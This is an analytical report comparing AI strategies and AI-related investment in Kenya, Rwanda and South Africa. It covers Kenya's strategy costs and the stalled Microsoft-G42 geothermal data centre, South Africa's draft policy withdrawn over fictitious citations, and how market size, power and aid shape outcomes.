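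*Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget* (Kimani, 2025) reports that the government needs at least 152 billion shillings to carry out the strategy by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure. The article describes this figure as an estimate of the cost, though its headline calls it a budget. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa’s technology hub* converts the sum to about $1.18 billion and says the government had not yet worked out how to finance it. Relative to GDP, Kenya's estimate is nearly twice the cost of Rwanda's policy, partly because Kenya plans to build data centres, while Rwanda planned only a blueprint for one.

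The European Union and Germany's development ministry paid to produce Kenya's AI strategy, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy*. The launch statement from Kenya's Ministry of ICT also thanked Canadian and British agencies. The 24-member working group included four people from the German development agency GIZ, three from the ICT ministry and one from Microsoft. Other participants had elected the group's members, and the membership list doesn't show who had the most influence. Still, both the main donor and the biggest prospective investor could learn about the government's plans before publication.

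Kenya's government released an implementation roadmap on 31 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap*. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2026) keeps the goal of three national data centres and adds technical standards. The centres should use geothermal energy from the Rift Valley, and each site's total electricity consumption should be less than 1.3 times that of its computers.

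The roadmap lists an inconsistent power supply and high electricity prices as major barriers to AI data centres, and says that fibre-optic broadband is available to only 13 percent of homes. The business site Khusoko reports that Kenyan electricity customers were without power for an average of 8.8 hours a month in the second half of 2023, compared with the regulator's benchmark of five.

At that rate, the grid would be down for about 106 hours a year. The roadmap calls for a class of data centre that is typically down for less than two hours a year. Batteries and generators can cover the difference, but they raise the cost of electricity, which is already a problem.

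### The stalled project at Olkaria

President William Ruto announced Kenya's largest AI project during a state visit to Washington in May 2024. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, were to invest $1 billion in a data centre about 100 kilometres north-west of Nairobi, powered by geothermal energy from Olkaria. Kenya's AI strategy came out ten months later and mentions a recently announced "green data centre" as part of the background. The strategy therefore cannot have attracted the project, though it might have helped the project continue.

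The companies had not broken ground on Microsoft's $1 billion data centre in Kenya by September 2025. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 President Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity. He said the centre would need a third of the country's capacity of about 3,000 megawatts, and that to run it, "we would need to shut off power for half the country".

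The full project was planned at about 1,000 megawatts, a third of Kenya's capacity, but early reports described a first phase of 100 megawatts, or about 3 percent. A power shortage could therefore explain why the project can't reach its full size, but it is a weaker explanation for why the first phase has not begun. Ruto also had a reason to emphasise electricity, because he was using the project to argue for a plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure.

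The other explanation is a lack of customers. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Microsoft wanted a guarantee that public bodies would buy a set amount of computing capacity each year, but the government would not commit to as much as Microsoft asked for. Semafor's sources say the technology ministry asked the Treasury to fund the project and did not get approval. The two accounts are consistent, since a purchase guarantee would tie up public money for years.

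If this is right, the government needed a budget for cloud services more than a strategy. The strategy says public procurement should favour AI products developed in Kenya, which would not have given Microsoft the revenue it wanted. Bloomberg's sources said the companies might redesign the project with a smaller first phase, which might need a smaller guarantee.

The ICT ministry insisted that the data centre project was "not failed or withdrawn", but it showed little sign of recovery. In September 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called it Microsoft's most stalled African project. The following month, Microsoft reportedly told staff it was closing the engineering operations of its development centre in Nairobi (Whitehead, *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*, 2026). Microsoft had opened that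 centre in 2019, six years before Kenya had a strategy. The loss of these engineering jobs could matter more for local skills than the delay to the data centre, which would employ few people once built.

Smaller projects have gone ahead. In September 2026 the American company Digital Realty opened NBO2, a data centre in Nairobi for cloud providers, banks and internet companies (allAfrica, *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid*, 2026). Bwire's *Digital Realty Invests $80 Million in Nairobi Data Center* (2026) gives the cost as $80 million. Airtel Africa's data-centre business started building a 44-megawatt centre outside Nairobi in September 2025. The strategy had come out only six months earlier, so it is unlikely to have prompted the project.

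Whitehead (2026), in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*, reports a much larger proposal by Amaco Energy Group to build an AI data centre on the coast that would not use the national grid. The plan would avoid the problem Ruto described, but not necessarily the one that troubled Microsoft, because Amaco would still have to find customers.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft

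South Africa published an AI policy framework in August 2024, which some trackers count as a strategy, and then drafted a full policy. The cabinet approved the draft on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April (Nozulela, 2026, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*). The draft proposed a special insurance fund and several new watchdogs, including an AI commission (Semafor, 2026, *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources*).

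The news site News24 then found that some of the academic sources in the draft did not exist. An internal review confirmed this, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. At least 10 percent of the academic references were fictitious, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026). Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them (Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026)).

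The government made the withdrawal official in a gazette notice dated 12 June (ITWeb, 2026). In August, Whitehead's *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (2026) reported that the country was missing from the Bank's map of economies with a strategy. Before the withdrawal, the law firm Fasken had expected a final policy by the end of the 2026/27 financial year in March 2027 (*South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment*, 2026). To meet that date, the government would now have to redraft the policy and consult the public again.

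Publishing a strategy is now even weaker evidence of a government's intentions, because AI tools have made it much easier to produce a long document that looks well researched. Journalists found South Africa's mistake by looking up the references. Investors are less likely to check, and smaller errors can go unnoticed. Kenya's roadmap, for instance, attributes Oxford Insights' readiness index to Stanford University.

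### Cloud investment without a strategy

Foreign technology companies invested heavily in South Africa long before the government drafted its AI policy. Microsoft opened data centres in Johannesburg and Cape Town in 2019, Amazon followed in Cape Town in 2020, and Google launched a cloud region in Johannesburg in early 2024. In 2022 Digital Realty paid about $1.7 billion for a majority stake in Teraco, the country's largest data-centre company. The price was more than 20 times what Digital Realty spent on its new Nairobi centre, although Teraco was an established business with many customers.

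Microsoft announced $329 million for South Africa in April 2026, the month the government withdrew its draft. The company plans to buy land, improve power and water supplies, and expand its existing data centres. Part or all of this money may not be new, because in March 2025 Microsoft promised 5.4 billion rand by the end of 2027, worth close to $329 million at early 2026 exchange rates. Adding the two figures could therefore count the same money twice.

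The Next Web attributes South Africa's advantage over Kenya to a larger commercial market and more predictable regulation. In South Africa, Microsoft can sell to banks, retailers and mining companies that already buy cloud services, so it has less need for a government guarantee.

Power supply doesn't explain South Africa's success as easily. The national electricity company imposed planned power cuts on most days in 2023, yet cloud companies continued to invest. They could use batteries and generators during the cuts, and they had enough paying customers to cover the expense. South Africa's grid is also more than 15 times the size of Kenya's, so a single data centre puts much less strain on it.

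South Africa's data protection law took effect in July 2020, and the government adopted a policy on data and cloud computing in 2024. Both may have reassured later investors, but the first Microsoft and Amazon data centres opened before either was in place. A country can therefore attract cloud companies without a national AI strategy, though it is unclear whether a strategy would have brought South Africa more investment.

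### Market size, power and aid

The three countries differ in almost everything investors care about. The figures in the table are rounded, and those for population, GDP and aid follow World Bank data. The GDP figures are for 2024 and the aid figures are for the early 2020s.

| | Rwanda | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income group | Low | Lower-middle | Upper-middle |
| Population | 14 million | 56 million | 64 million |
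| GDP | $14 billion | $120 billion | $400 billion |
| Electricity capacity | About 400 megawatts | About 3,000 megawatts | More than 50,000 megawatts |
| Aid as a share of national income | Roughly 8–10% | Roughly 2–3% | Under 1% |
| National AI strategy | Since 2023 | Since 2025 | None |

Rwanda's whole electricity system could not run the full-scale data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned for Kenya, and its economy is less than a twentieth the size of South Africa's. Even an excellent strategy could hardly make up for such differences, so it would be unfair to judge Rwanda's policy by whether it attracted a large cloud company.

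It is fairer to judge Rwanda's policy by whether it brought in money that a small, poor country could realistically expect. Rwanda looks more successful by that standard, and most of the money has come from donors.

| Country | Project | Amount | Type | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Gates Foundation's AI hub | $7.5 million, later about $17 million | Grant | After the strategy |
| Rwanda and other countries | OpenAI and the Gates Foundation's clinic programme | $50 million | Pilot, partly paid in technology | After Rwanda's strategy |
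| Kenya | Microsoft and G42's data centre | $1 billion | Commercial, stalled | Before the strategy |
| Kenya | Digital Realty's data centre | $80 million | Commercial, open | After the strategy |
| South Africa | Digital Realty's stake in Teraco | About $1.7 billion | Commercial, completed | No strategy |
| South Africa | Microsoft's expansion | $329 million | Commercial, announced | No strategy |

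A strategy might appeal more to donors than to companies, partly because it lists projects to fund. A foundation can also achieve something with $7.5 million, while a cloud company needs years of sales to recover the cost of a data centre. The Gates Foundation has backed a similar AI hub in Nigeria, which also had at least a draft strategy. This is consistent with donors preferring countries with a plan.

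But donors were often involved before a strategy existed. GIZ and the World Economic Forum's centre were working with Rwanda's government before it had a policy, and European and German money paid for Kenya's strategy. Later grants may come from these relationships rather than from the strategy. Donors also don't seem to require a strategy. GIZ's AI programme has worked in South Africa and Uganda as well as Rwanda and Kenya, and its *AI Playbook* (2025), a guide for policymakers, profiles all four countries.

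Three cases cannot separate these explanations. South Africa has the highest income, the largest market and the most electricity, followed by Kenya and then Rwanda. Dependence on aid follows the reverse order, so the two countries with a strategy, Rwanda and Kenya, also receive more aid relative to their income. One would expect donors to fund Rwanda and companies to invest in South Africa even if strategies had no effect.

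Timing is also a problem, because Kenya's strategy is less than two years old and a large data centre can take longer than that to negotiate and build. News outlets favour big announcements, so the record probably leaves out many small grants and purchases.

Comparing Rwanda with other low-income African countries that have no strategy, such as Malawi and Burundi, would be more informative. Researchers could list every AI grant and foreign technology project in each country from about 2018, five years before Rwanda's cabinet approved its policy. If AI grants to Rwanda rose after 2023 by much more than its other aid did, and the other countries saw no similar rise, that would considerably strengthen the case that strategies attract donors.
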